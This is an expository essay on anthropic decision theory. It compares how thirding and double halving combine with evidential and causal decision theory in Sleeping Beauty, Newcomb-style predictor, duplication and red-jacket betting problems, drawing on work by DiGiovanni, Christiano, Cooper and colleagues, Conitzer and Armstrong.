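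The CDT halver's choice also depends on when the predictor acts. If he filled the boxes last week, then by her own standard a switch to EDT would lose her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so she would keep CDT and become a thirder. If he will read her program next week, a switch to EDT is worth $499,000 to her. An EDT thirder would avoid CDT in either case, provided she takes her own change of rules as evidence of what he predicted.

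Binding leaves her choices in all other problems unchanged. That is an advantage if she is content with them, but she has to foresee each bad bet and know the right response to it. In a comment on DiGiovanni's essay, Wei Dai points out that an agent may prefer not to fix a policy because its later self will have more computing power and can find a better one. Becoming updateless would let the later self do the calculation while still aiming at what the earlier self wanted, but it would also change the agent's choices in many other problems. An agent that rewrites itself to avoid losing $4.85 will also hand over $100 when the coin has landed tails, if its fixed prior predates the toss.

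### A loss that she would not want to prevent

Beauty can work out how much money these repairs would save her because on Sunday she knows where she is. An EDT thirder without that knowledge may approve of the pair of rules that is losing it money. DiGiovanni mentions an objection about "managing the anthropic news", which means arranging for copies of oneself to exist so that a good outcome looks more likely.

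Suppose an agent cares only about how much a charity receives. It has $10, which it can donate or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. Any winnings go to the charity. The agent can also plan to make 1,000 copies of itself if the ticket wins, each with exactly the evidence the agent has before buying the ticket.

The ticket is worth $1 on average, and making copies doesn't change that. But if the agent expects to follow the plan, then as a thirder it gives winning a weight of 0.01 × 1,001, or 10.01, and losing a weight of 0.99, so its credence that the ticket wins is about 91%. Under EDT, this makes the plan worth $91, compared with $10 for a direct donation.

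A double halver would value the plan at $1 and refuse it. A CDT thirder would also refuse, because buying the ticket can't cause the agent to be one of the copies. But the EDT thirder would expect to lose $81 by becoming either of these agents. To prevent the mistake, it would have to bind itself earlier, while it still had evidence unavailable to any of the copies. DiGiovanni finds this behaviour counterintuitive but thinks it is no worse for EDT than familiar counterexamples without copies.

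### Christiano's calculator

The mismatch between EDT and thirding can arise without a coin that changes the number of awakenings. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a fixed number of agents. An agent has 50% credence in a mathematical statement X and checks it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. The calculator displays "true". At what odds should the agent bet on X?

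Christiano thinks the answer is clearly 99%. But suppose the universe contains a large number N of copies of the agent, each with its own calculator, and the agent cares about their total winnings. Someone offers every copy whose calculator shows "true" a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win a total of $0.99N. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and lose a total of $10N. An agent that first raises its credence in X to 99% and then applies EDT values the bet at 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N, or about $0.88N, and accepts. Before looking at the display, it would have valued the same policy at ½ × 0.99N − ½ × 10N, or about −$4.5N.

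According to Christiano, the agent counts the display twice, once in its credence and again when it considers how many copies are betting alongside it. He keeps EDT and removes the first count. If the agent enters its original 50% into the calculation, it will risk up to $99 to win $1, the odds that match 99% confidence. On his view, updating already happens inside the expected-utility calculation, so an EDT agent should not also update beforehand.

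When there are many copies, this amounts to double halving. Some copy will almost certainly see "true" whether or not X is true, so a double halver's credence in X stays near 50%. With fewer copies, the credences differ. The figures below assume that each calculator errs independently.

| Number of copies | Double halver's credence in X | Thirder's credence in X | Most an EDT double halver would risk to win $1 | Most an EDT thirder would risk to win $1 |
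|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | $99 | $99 |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | $99 | $195 |
| 100 | 61% | 99% | $99 | $4,926 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% | $99 | $8,918 |

The double halver always bets sensibly, but her confidence in a piece of arithmetic falls as more people check it. The thirder's confidence stays at 99% while her bets become reckless. A CDT thirder avoids both problems. She is 99% confident in X and counts only her own bet, so she risks up to $99.

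### Fitting beliefs to choices

Whether an EDT agent should make the change in the calculator case depends partly on what credences are for. DiGiovanni uses "pragmatism" for the view that one should endorse a rule for self-locating belief only if one chooses by it and the choices are good. A pragmatist sees no other reason to prefer one such rule to another. So if EDT works badly with thirding, a pragmatist EDT agent has no reason to be a thirder.

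Christiano supports a view of this kind by examining the usual justifications for updating. These rely either on counting the observers who would have the same evidence or on showing that an agent who doesn't update will lose money. An EDT agent already counts the observers when it adds up its copies' winnings, and in the calculator case the agent who updates loses money. So he thinks neither justification gives an EDT agent a reason to update before calculating.

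DiGiovanni objects that the pragmatist view makes beliefs about the world depend on things that are irrelevant to whether they are true. Suppose Beauty is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct. On the pragmatist view, EDT would call for a credence of 1/2 in heads and CDT for 1/3, so a good paper on decision theory could change her credence about the coin. Her credence would also depend on how much she cares about the money her other instances win. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject in which people adjust their beliefs to their values in this way.

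A pragmatist could reply that "credence" here only means a number used in a calculation. In the calculator case, the EDT double halver enters 50% and acts with 99% confidence, and the pragmatist may call the 99% her belief. This removes most of the strangeness, but it also weakens the claim that the Dutch book supports halving. If the odds she bets at determine her belief, a Beauty who uses EDT and double halving has a credence of 2/3 in tails, just as a thirder does.

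DiGiovanni also questions whether beliefs need a practical justification. Someone who would make only one decision in her life would have no series of bets to protect against, but she would still have reason to form her beliefs carefully. Christiano lets considerations such as simplicity guide the choice of a prior, and DiGiovanni sees no principled reason to exclude them when choosing how to update. Dutch book arguments show a fault in the EDT thirder only if one already accepts that her choices should fit together over time, or that she should act on the policy that was best in advance.

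One could argue for thirding without mentioning bets or relying on EDT or CDT. DiGiovanni splits the probability of one's evidence in a given world into two factors, the share of observers there who have that evidence and the probability that one would exist there at all. If each of Beauty's awakenings counts as a separate observer, they all have the same evidence, so the first factor is 1 on both heads and tails. Her credence in heads is then 1/3 if she was twice as likely to exist in a world with two awakenings as in a world with one, and 1/2 if she was certain to exist in either. In the second case, her credence rises to Lewis's 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. DiGiovanni considers both 1/3 and 1/2 defensible. The second factor is hard to assess, and the argument won't persuade people who find it meaningless.

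The edit would also reduce a thirder's expected accuracy if she sums her inaccuracy over awakenings. Her expected total inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score, is 1/3 if she stays a thirder and 3/8 if she becomes a halver. If she cares about accuracy as well as money, she has to weigh this loss of accuracy against the money she would save on her bets. A binding would not change her credences.

The mathematics of matched pairs does not show which of the two sides is right. Conitzer warns against judging credences by the money they earn. That warning applies to the Dutch book against the EDT thirder, because replacing EDT with CDT stops the loss without changing her credences.

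Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, is surprised that people adjust their beliefs about such cases to bet a certain way, "instead of just, you know, betting that way." An EDT thirder who wakes without having bound herself can't just bet that way, because her own rules favour the losing bet. To avoid that bet, she has to bind herself or change her decision rule by Sunday.

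## Predictors and imperfect copies

The theorems about matched pairs assume that only exact copies of the agent depend on its policy, such as Beauty at her other awakening or the driver at the other intersection. But a predictor's forecast also depends on the agent's policy, and a sibling who reasons similarly will tend to make the same choice. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses once and knows where it is, so thirding and double halving give it the same credences, and a CDT agent takes both boxes under either rule. One proposed repair keeps CDT and changes the agent's beliefs about where it is.

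### A predictor that may be simulating the agent

A predictor could predict an agent's choice by simulating it. The simulated agent would see the same two boxes, so an agent that sees them could not tell whether it was the real one. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if the predictor is perfectly accurate and the agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, taking one box is worth $499,500 more to a CDT agent than taking both. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money.

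The same method works for the 75% accurate predictor, whose behaviour Cooper and colleagues reproduce with a fair coin. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random, with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only one. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder therefore has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, and by causal reckoning taking one box gains

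1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

Multiplying this figure by 1.5, the average number of choices the agent makes per run, gives $499,000, which is exactly the difference between the two policies' average payoffs.

A double halver has a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation and also takes one box under CDT. The two rules for self-locating belief lead to different choices under CDT when the transparent box holds more. If it holds $400,000, taking one box is still the better policy, with an average of $750,000 against $650,000. But the CDT halver expects taking one box to gain her $250,000 and lose her $300,000, so she takes both. The four combinations of rules divide the same way they did over the price of Beauty's ticket.

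| Combination | Largest sum in the transparent box at which the agent still takes one |
|---|---|
| Best policy in advance | $500,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $500,000 |
| EDT with double halving | $500,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $666,667 |
| CDT with double halving | $333,333 |

The credence of 1/3 depends on what we assume about the coin. The predictor could instead always run one simulation and act against its result a quarter of the time. The agent then makes two choices per run, and a thirder has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. With $1,000 in the transparent box, taking one box gains $249,500 per choice, which over two choices is again $499,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that the set of policies a CDT thirder can accept is the same whichever simulation model it uses.

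This makes the choice more secure than the belief behind it. If the predictor runs simulations, there is a fact about how many, but otherwise neither 1/3 nor 1/2 is an estimate of anything. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even without simulations, an agent should perhaps identify with whatever part of the predictor acts as the agent does, because only behaviour or function should matter to what an agent might be.

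Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. People could build some predictors today, using statistical patterns in measurements of the participants and facts about their lives. Such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but it simulates nobody, and Neal argues that a participant should take both boxes, as CDT recommends. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is right that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulated participant would be conscious and unable to tell that it was simulated. CDT would then recommend taking one box.

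Neal's view keeps the agent's credences tied to facts about the predictor, but it leaves the gap in payoffs when the predictor predicts well from statistics alone. To close that gap while using CDT, an agent has to give some credence to being something that may not exist.

### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues describe such cases with a dependence function, which gives the policy of some other part of the world (a "dependant") for each policy the agent might have. If the agent takes one box with probability p, an exact copy does so with probability F(p) = p. The 75% accurate predictor fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

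Some dependants behave as if they drew independent samples of the agent's acts and then followed a fixed rule, which may involve chance. The agent can treat each sample as a simulation and apply thirding to all of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the dependence function can be written as a polynomial, with no negative coefficients, in the probabilities of the agent's acts.

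The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this test. Since F(0) = 0, the dependant must never perform the act when none of its samples shows the agent performing it. It must also always perform the act at p = 1/2, where F equals 1. But there is a probability of 1/2ᴺ that none of N samples from an even lottery shows the agent performing the act, and the dependant would then fail to act.

Neal notes that a predictor might also combine several simulations because single ones are unreliable, and that a participant may then do best to choose at random. Choosing at random can also be best when the simulations are reliable. Suppose the predictor runs three and fills the opaque box if at least two of them take one box. Then F(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which is nearly flat close to p = 1, so an agent that occasionally takes both boxes rarely loses the million. With $400,000 in the transparent box, the agent's best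 policy is to take both about 7% of the time, which averages about $1,014,000. A CDT thirder who counts the simulations can follow this policy without wanting to depart from it.

### A twin who is more indecisive

Cooper and colleagues test the method on a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Theodora decides twice, the second time with no memory of the first, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise, Dorothea gets nothing for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff.

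The twins reason alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to do so at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, and with probability 5/6 did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two awakenings there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

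If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act makes a difference only when the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This is worth 3 to Dorothea if Theodora cooperates at the other awakening too, which has probability F(p). The value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is therefore

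6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

In advance, the policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Theodora's chance at each awakening | CDT gain from cooperating now | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.29 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.29 | 2.08 |

The first three policies are ratifiable, but always cooperating isn't, because Dorothea would rather defect when she expects all the other simulations to cooperate. Only the policy of cooperating about 88% of the time is ex ante optimal, and cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst policy.

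The repair therefore permits the best policy but does not select it, and the same was true of CDT with thirding in the A/B game. If Dorothea expects always to defect, she would gain about 0.11 by binding herself to the 88% policy, provided Theodora responds to a binding as she does to any other policy.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

In a second version, a drug confuses Dorothea one time in five and makes her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects the probability that Theodora cooperates at both awakenings to be the same, so at each awakening F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1). Always cooperating is the best policy and is worth 2.9, while always defecting is worth 2.1.

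No finite number of samples reproduces a square root exactly, but Cooper and colleagues show that Theodora can get as close as she likes by taking more samples and applying F to the proportion that cooperate. With enough samples, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy in this example. For any continuous dependence function, the best policies for these approximations converge on the best policies for the original problem.

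Their more direct method dispenses with simulations. A CDT thirder's test of a policy depends only on what happens when the policy changes slightly, so it is enough to describe how each dependant responds to small changes. Let π be the agent's present policy and π′ the one it moves a small step ε towards. The method, called Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), gives each dependant a weight ρ and a transformation τ such that, for small ε,

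F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε × ρ × [τ(π′) − F(π)].

The transformation replaces each of the agent's acts with an act or lottery for the dependant, and τ(π′) is the average of these under π′. The weight is how fast the dependant moves towards that average. The transformation and the weight can both vary with π.

An agent using GGT then sets its credence in being at position s to

ρ(s) × E[#(s)] / Σ ρ(s′) × E[#(s′)],

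where ρ(s) is the weight of the dependant that acts at s, E[#(s)] is the expected number of times that s occurs, and the sum runs over all positions. Exact copies can all have a weight of 1, which gives ordinary thirding. When the agent imagines being a dependant and taking act a, it supposes that the dependant does τ(a) instead.

The main theorem has the same form as the one for exact copies. If every dependence function is differentiable, a policy is compatible with CDT and GGT if and only if no small step towards any act raises its ex ante value to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore compatible, and policies at local peaks or flat points may be too.

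In the second twin problem, Dorothea can give herself a weight of 1 and Theodora a weight of 2. Since Theodora acts twice, Dorothea's credence is 1/5 that she is Dorothea and 4/5 that she is Theodora. After allowing for the drug, she loses 1.6 by cooperating if she is Dorothea and gains 0.6 if she is Theodora. Her expected gain is 0.16, whatever policy she expects to follow, so she cooperates. Cooper and colleagues instead give Dorothea's position a weight of 0.8, which makes the credences 1/6 and 5/6 and the expected gain 1/6. The transformation they pair with this weight satisfies their formula only at p = 1/2, but she still prefers to cooperate.

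The weights are never unique because, as with the simulation models, one can raise a weight and shrink the effect of each act to compensate. GGT therefore determines which policies a CDT agent can accept, but not what the agent should believe.

GGT also works in some cases where differences in evidence make ordinary thirding fail. Suppose the twins in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours. Dorothea can see which twin she is, so a thirder in her position gives no credence to being Theodora and defects under CDT, although Theodora's choice still follows hers. Cooper and colleagues trace this failure to a mismatch between the things an agent thinks it might be and the things whose policies depend on its own. GGT assigns credence according to that dependence, so the difference in shoe colour doesn't change the credences.

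### Problems that no credence can repair

GGT needs each dependant to respond smoothly. Cooper and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when one doesn't. A predictor poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if the agent's policy gave any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine −100, and leaving the bottle alone 0. The best policy is never to drink.

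An agent that expects to follow this policy believes that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor's model of itself, its act makes no difference, since the real agent will leave the wine alone. The agent therefore prefers to drink if it has any credence in being the real agent, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

Cooper and colleagues turn this example into an impossibility theorem about rules for self-locating belief. A rule is "faithful" if an agent following it gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that may exist, and believes that, if it is that copy, taking an act makes the copy more likely to take that act. A rule is "fanciful" if it sometimes gives positive credence to a position that has no chance of occurring. In the wine problem, the best policy is incompatible with CDT under any rule that is faithful and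 not fanciful. GGT is faithful and not fanciful, but it doesn't apply to the wine problem because the dependence function jumps.

A fanciful agent could refuse the wine because it feared that the bottle was poisoned, even though it was sure that it would never drink and that the predictor knew this. Allowing such beliefs doesn't make the project succeed in general. Cooper and colleagues construct more problems with jumps. In these problems, any rule that always permits the best policy must also permit every genuine lottery between the two acts, even though some of those lotteries are worse than others.

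The jump matters more than the harshness of the penalty. Suppose the predictor runs 100 simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The chance of poison then varies smoothly with the agent's probability of drinking, and the best policy is to drink about once in 20,000 offers. A CDT thirder who counts the simulations can follow this policy.

Like ordinary thirding, GGT requires independent randomisation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulated agent did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the real and simulated agents can randomise independently, the best policy is to take each box half the time, which gains $0.50 on average and is the only policy compatible with CDT and thirding.

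If the real agent and its simulation always make matching random choices, every purchase yields an empty box, and the best policy is to buy nothing. But an agent that expects to buy nothing thinks each box has a 1/2 chance of holding $3. Buying one then looks worth $0.50 if the agent is real, and it has no preference if it is the simulation, so it prefers to buy as long as it gives any credence to being real.

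### The evidential standard of "best in advance"

Cooper and colleagues judge policies by an evidential standard, so the policy they call best in advance may be one that a CDT agent would not want to commit to. This can happen when the predictor works from the agent's DNA. Someone who could choose the agent's genes before its birth would have a causal reason to choose ones that lead it to take one box. The evidential and causal standards agree only if one judges policies from a time so early that all the dependence is causal.

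The theorem therefore doesn't show that a CDT agent would adopt GGT. Suppose that a CDT agent with ordinary credences can write its own successor after a predictor has read its genes and filled the boxes. A successor that uses GGT would take one box. To the agent, switching to GGT would only lose $1,000, as would switching to EDT at that stage, so it chooses a successor that takes both boxes. By the evidential standard, the same change is a gain of $499,000 if the predictor is 75% accurate.

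An agent that already uses CDT with GGT might judge the edit differently. It could treat the prediction as also depending on its decision about the edit, and give some credence to being the predictor's model of itself making that decision. Writing a successor that takes one box would then look better to it. So each agent could keep its original credences, and neither would have reason by its own standard to adopt the other's.

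A causal standard can also apply to many agents at once. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a decision theory by how a population would fare if an outside intervention imposed it on everyone.

### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

In the gene-based problem, a CDT agent does not want to change once the prediction has been made. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which a CDT agent would still pay to escape its own later choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer cannot randomize in a way she can't predict.

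Whichever box the buyer takes holds $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses $0.25 on average. Under EDT he refuses to buy. Under CDT he estimates the probability that each box holds money without conditioning on his own choice. At least one box is always full, so this probability is at least 1/2 for one of them. He expects to gain at least $0.50 from that box after paying for it, so he buys it.

Suppose the sale is on Tuesday, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. On Monday the CDT buyer treats his Tuesday choice like any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He has then lost money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent that used EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would use CDT on Tuesday.

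They assume the buyer can't bind himself on Monday. If he could, he would make a surprising choice. The table applies if the seller foresees bound choices as well as free ones.

| Monday's choice | Value by CDT on Monday | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep CDT and face the sale | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Pay to cancel | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Bind himself to buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Bind himself to the box more likely to be full | At least $0.50 | −$0.25 |

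If the buyer's only alternative to CDT were an EDT successor, which would buy nothing, he would pay up to $0.25 to switch. Given a free choice, he would instead commit to buying a particular box, because a choice made on Monday cannot affect what the seller did on Sunday. He would lose as much on average as if he had made no commitment. An agent with an incentive to change its rules after a prediction may therefore choose a change that doesn't help.

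Any accuracy above 1/2 is enough if the seller adjusts the prize, which is Oesterheld and Conitzer's answer to a defender of CDT who might say that nobody could predict the buyer this well. At 55% accuracy, for example, any prize between $2.00 and about $2.22 tempts the buyer and earns the seller a profit. People are often predictable even when this makes them lose. By October 2020, one rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

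Tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would help the buyer, but CDT never strictly favours tossing one, and the seller can discourage it by emptying both boxes when she sees him toss a coin. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help in the original sale, because no option is ratifiable there. If the buyer expects to take one box, he prefers the other, and if he expects to take neither, he prefers to buy one.

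Another possible change to CDT is to follow the policy it would have favoured before the agent's first decision. The buyer would then not pay on Monday, but he would still buy a box if the sale were his only decision. The change also makes the theory's recommendations depend on trivial earlier choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The modified theory may recommend taking one box, but it would recommend taking two if the agent had had no decision to make on Thursday.

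The buyer could make a smaller change, keeping the causal way of comparing acts but giving up a single credence in each possibility. He would consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each purchase by the distribution on which it does worst. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would then buy nothing and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

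EDT agents can also disagree with their later selves. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit to taking one box, but it takes both once it sees the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the CDT buyer's case worse because nothing between Monday and Tuesday changes what he controls or knows. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a blog post about the same argument, Abram agrees that only CDT is open to this kind of Dutch book but is unsure how much weight such arguments deserve.

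### Evidential reasoning across different evidence

An EDT agent does well with a predictor because it treats its choice as evidence of the prediction. Reasoning this way can also make it lose money when its choice is evidence about decisions made with different information. Conitzer shows this with a Dutch book in which Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. A fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

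Before the experiment, a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". At every awakening in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if it lands on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 either way, because she pays 44 and receives 42 on "grey", and pays 68 and receives 66 on "opposite".

In a white room, thirders and double halvers agree. Three equally likely sequences of rooms include a white one, and each includes it once, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. Under CDT the bet in front of her is worth 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than its price, and she refuses. Under EDT she expects to make the same choice in a black room, because the two colours play symmetrical parts. Accepting is then worth

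2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4,

so she accepts in both kinds of room and loses. She also accepts the first bet, which is worth 1 to her in advance.

She makes the same mistake as in the game with the three-sided coin. White walls rule out the sequence of black followed by grey, the only one in which a bet made in a black room loses. Briggs's proof that EDT halvers are safe from Dutch books doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening.

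An EDT agent could escape by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer grants that this would be reasonable if a brain scan showed that separate parts of her brain made the decisions in white and black rooms. He thinks it is unreasonable if the scan shows that colour has no influence, or if she has no scan. Even a fairly loose resemblance between the two decisions leaves her vulnerable. If accepting in the white room raises her credence that she accepts in the black one by c, compared with refusing, the second bet is worth 6c − 2 to her, so she accepts it whenever c is above 1/3.

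Before the experiment, she would pay up to 3 to bind herself to refuse the second bet. She could instead switch to CDT or, as with the three-sided coin, ignore the difference between the two colours when forming her credences. A double halver who knew only that her room was not grey would have credence 1/2 in "opposite" and would value the bet at −3, as she did in advance.

The problem doesn't depend on memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike, share a bank account and cannot communicate. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. Each has credence 2/3 that the other is also awake, and expects her to choose the same way. Each values the bet at 4 and accepts it, and the shared account loses 2 for certain.

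## Copies that value only their own payoffs

Conitzer's two bettors share a bank account, so each wants the other to win. The theorems about matched pairs also assume that every instance of the agent wants the same outcome. But if a machine duplicated someone overnight, the two people might want different outcomes, with each wanting breakfast for herself.

Copies can be exactly alike and still want different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but mean different countries by "my country".

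### Paying 1 to give 3

Suppose a machine turns one agent into two exact copies, Left and Right. Each can pay 1 to give the other 3. Neither knows which copy it is, and each cares only about its own payoff. Each gains 2 if both pay and nothing if both refuse.

A CDT copy refuses to pay. Paying costs it 1 whether it is Left or Right, and doesn't cause the other copy to pay. Its credence about which copy it is therefore makes no difference, and it refuses under both thirding and double halving. For the same reason, a selfish CDT agent that may be a predictor's simulation still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

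Before the duplication, the original may instead care equally about both successors. Each payment is then a net gain of 2, since one successor loses 1 and the other gains 3. The original would bind both to pay, and would give up as much as 4 to be able to do so. If it could bind only one, it would still gain 2.

Selfish EDT copies don't need to be bound to pay while they remain alike. Each expects the other to do as it does, so paying is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and refusing is worth 0. The match between them need not be perfect. If deciding to pay rather than refuse raises a copy's credence by c that the other pays, paying is worth 3c − 1 more to it than refusing, so it pays whenever c is above 1/3.

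When the copies have different evidence, the result depends on how they differ. If Left wakes in a red room and Right in a blue one, an EDT copy may still treat the two choices as linked, in which case both pay. Each copy then earns 2, whereas Conitzer's bettors lost money by linking choices across rooms. If an act is evidence only about choices made with exactly the same evidence, as Tewolde and colleagues assume, both copies refuse to pay.

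Now suppose that the copies know which is which, Left chooses first, and Right sees what Left did. If Left has paid, Right can keep the 3 and refuse to pay. If Left has refused, Right would lose 1 by paying and gain nothing. So Right refuses either way. Left can predict this, so it refuses too.

| Copies | While they are alike | When Right sees Left's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, each caring only for itself | Both refuse | Both refuse |
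| EDT, each caring only for itself | Both pay | Both refuse |
| CDT or EDT, each caring equally for both | Both pay | Both pay |

The original could change the result without changing the credence rule or the decision rule, as the bottom row shows. If it made each copy value both copies' payoffs, even a CDT copy would pay, because its payment causes a net gain of 2.

### The red-jacket bet

In the duplication example, the whole benefit of paying goes to the other copy. A bet that affects only the person who takes it raises a different problem. In the appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni adapts an example from Joe Carlsmith in which ten people enter a room and God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them, chosen at random, and if it lands tails, on all ten. God then offers everyone in a red jacket a bet that wins 1 + C on heads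 and loses 1 on tails. The wearers can't see one another, and they all reason the same way.

Before the toss, each person has a 1/20 chance of wearing a jacket on heads and a 1/2 chance of wearing one on tails. The policy of accepting is therefore worth

1/20 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 1,

which is negative for any C below 9. At C = 4, for example, it loses each person 0.25 on average.

A thirder who finds herself in a red jacket has a credence of 1/11 in heads, because tails produces ten times as many wearers. If she follows CDT, she values the bet at 1/11 × (1 + C) − 10/11 = (C − 9)/11, so she accepts only when C is above 9. Her bet doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, so this is the right answer whether or not she cares about the others.

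A double halver reasons that someone was going to wear a jacket whichever way the coin landed, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If she follows EDT and cares only about herself, she values the bet at ½(1 + C) − ½ = C/2. She therefore accepts whenever C is above 0, which is far too low a threshold.

| Wearer's rules and concern | Value of the bet to her at C = 4 | Accepts when C is above |
|---|---|---|
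| CDT with thirding | −0.45 | 9 |
| EDT with thirding, for herself only | −0.45 | 9 |
| EDT with double halving, for herself only | 2.00 | 0 |
| EDT with double halving, for all ten | −2.50 | 9 |
| EDT with thirding, for all ten | −8.64 | 99 |

Selfishness therefore changes which credence rule suits EDT. A selfish EDT agent counts only her own payoff, so her credence has to reflect the number of wearers. For the same reason, Briggs's Dutch book doesn't work against an EDT thirder who cares only about the winnings of her present awakening. She values the waking bet as a CDT thirder does and refuses it.

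One can see why by supposing that the choices don't affect how many copies there are, and that only copies with the same evidence receive payoffs. A selfish EDT thirder then values a policy at the expected total payoff of all the copies divided by their expected number, so she chooses the policy with the highest expected total. A selfish EDT double halver averages the payoffs within each world and weights each average by that world's prior probability. In the red-jacket bet, if the coin lands heads, the halver's average leaves out the nine people without jackets.

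DiGiovanni also considers a double halver who cares about all ten people but doubts that the others will choose exactly as she does, since unconscious differences might affect their choices. If her accepting raises by 0.8 her credence that each other wearer accepts, she counts only 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 other losses on tails. She then accepts when C is above 7.2, a threshold that is still too low.

The halver's error also depends on whether people can see the numbers on their cubicle doors, which has nothing to do with the coin. If the coin landed heads, someone would see a 4 only if God had picked that cubicle. A halver who sees a 4 therefore lowers her credence in heads to 1/11, and if she is selfish, she now chooses correctly. Any other number would have the same effect.

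DiGiovanni uses the bet to argue that double halving is not always best when judged in advance, even for someone committed to EDT. He knows of no peer-reviewed example in which agents share the same evidence but might choose differently. The selfish version doesn't depend on such an example, because the halver goes wrong even if she is certain that all the wearers choose alike.

### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

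Armstrong's anthropic decision theory works without a credence rule, because the agent never has to estimate how likely it is to be a particular copy. The theory uses only the prior probabilities of whole worlds, what the agent values in each, and which combinations of choices its copies can make.

He applies the theory to a coupon that works like Beauty's ticket on tails. He also considers a version with no Sunday Beauty, in which a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. The most an agent should pay for the coupon depends on what the agent cares about.

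| What the agent values | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause, such as making paperclips | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of its copies, or of everyone | 2/3 |
| The average welfare of its copies | 1/2 |
| The average welfare of its copies and ten other people | 0.65 |
| Itself, identified by physical continuity | 2/3 |
| Itself, identified by psychological continuity | 1/2 |

An agent devoted to a cause counts two profits on tails, and so does one that adds up its copies' welfare. An agent that averages over its copies counts only one. If the average also includes other people, an extra copy barely changes the size of the population, so the price moves towards 2/3.

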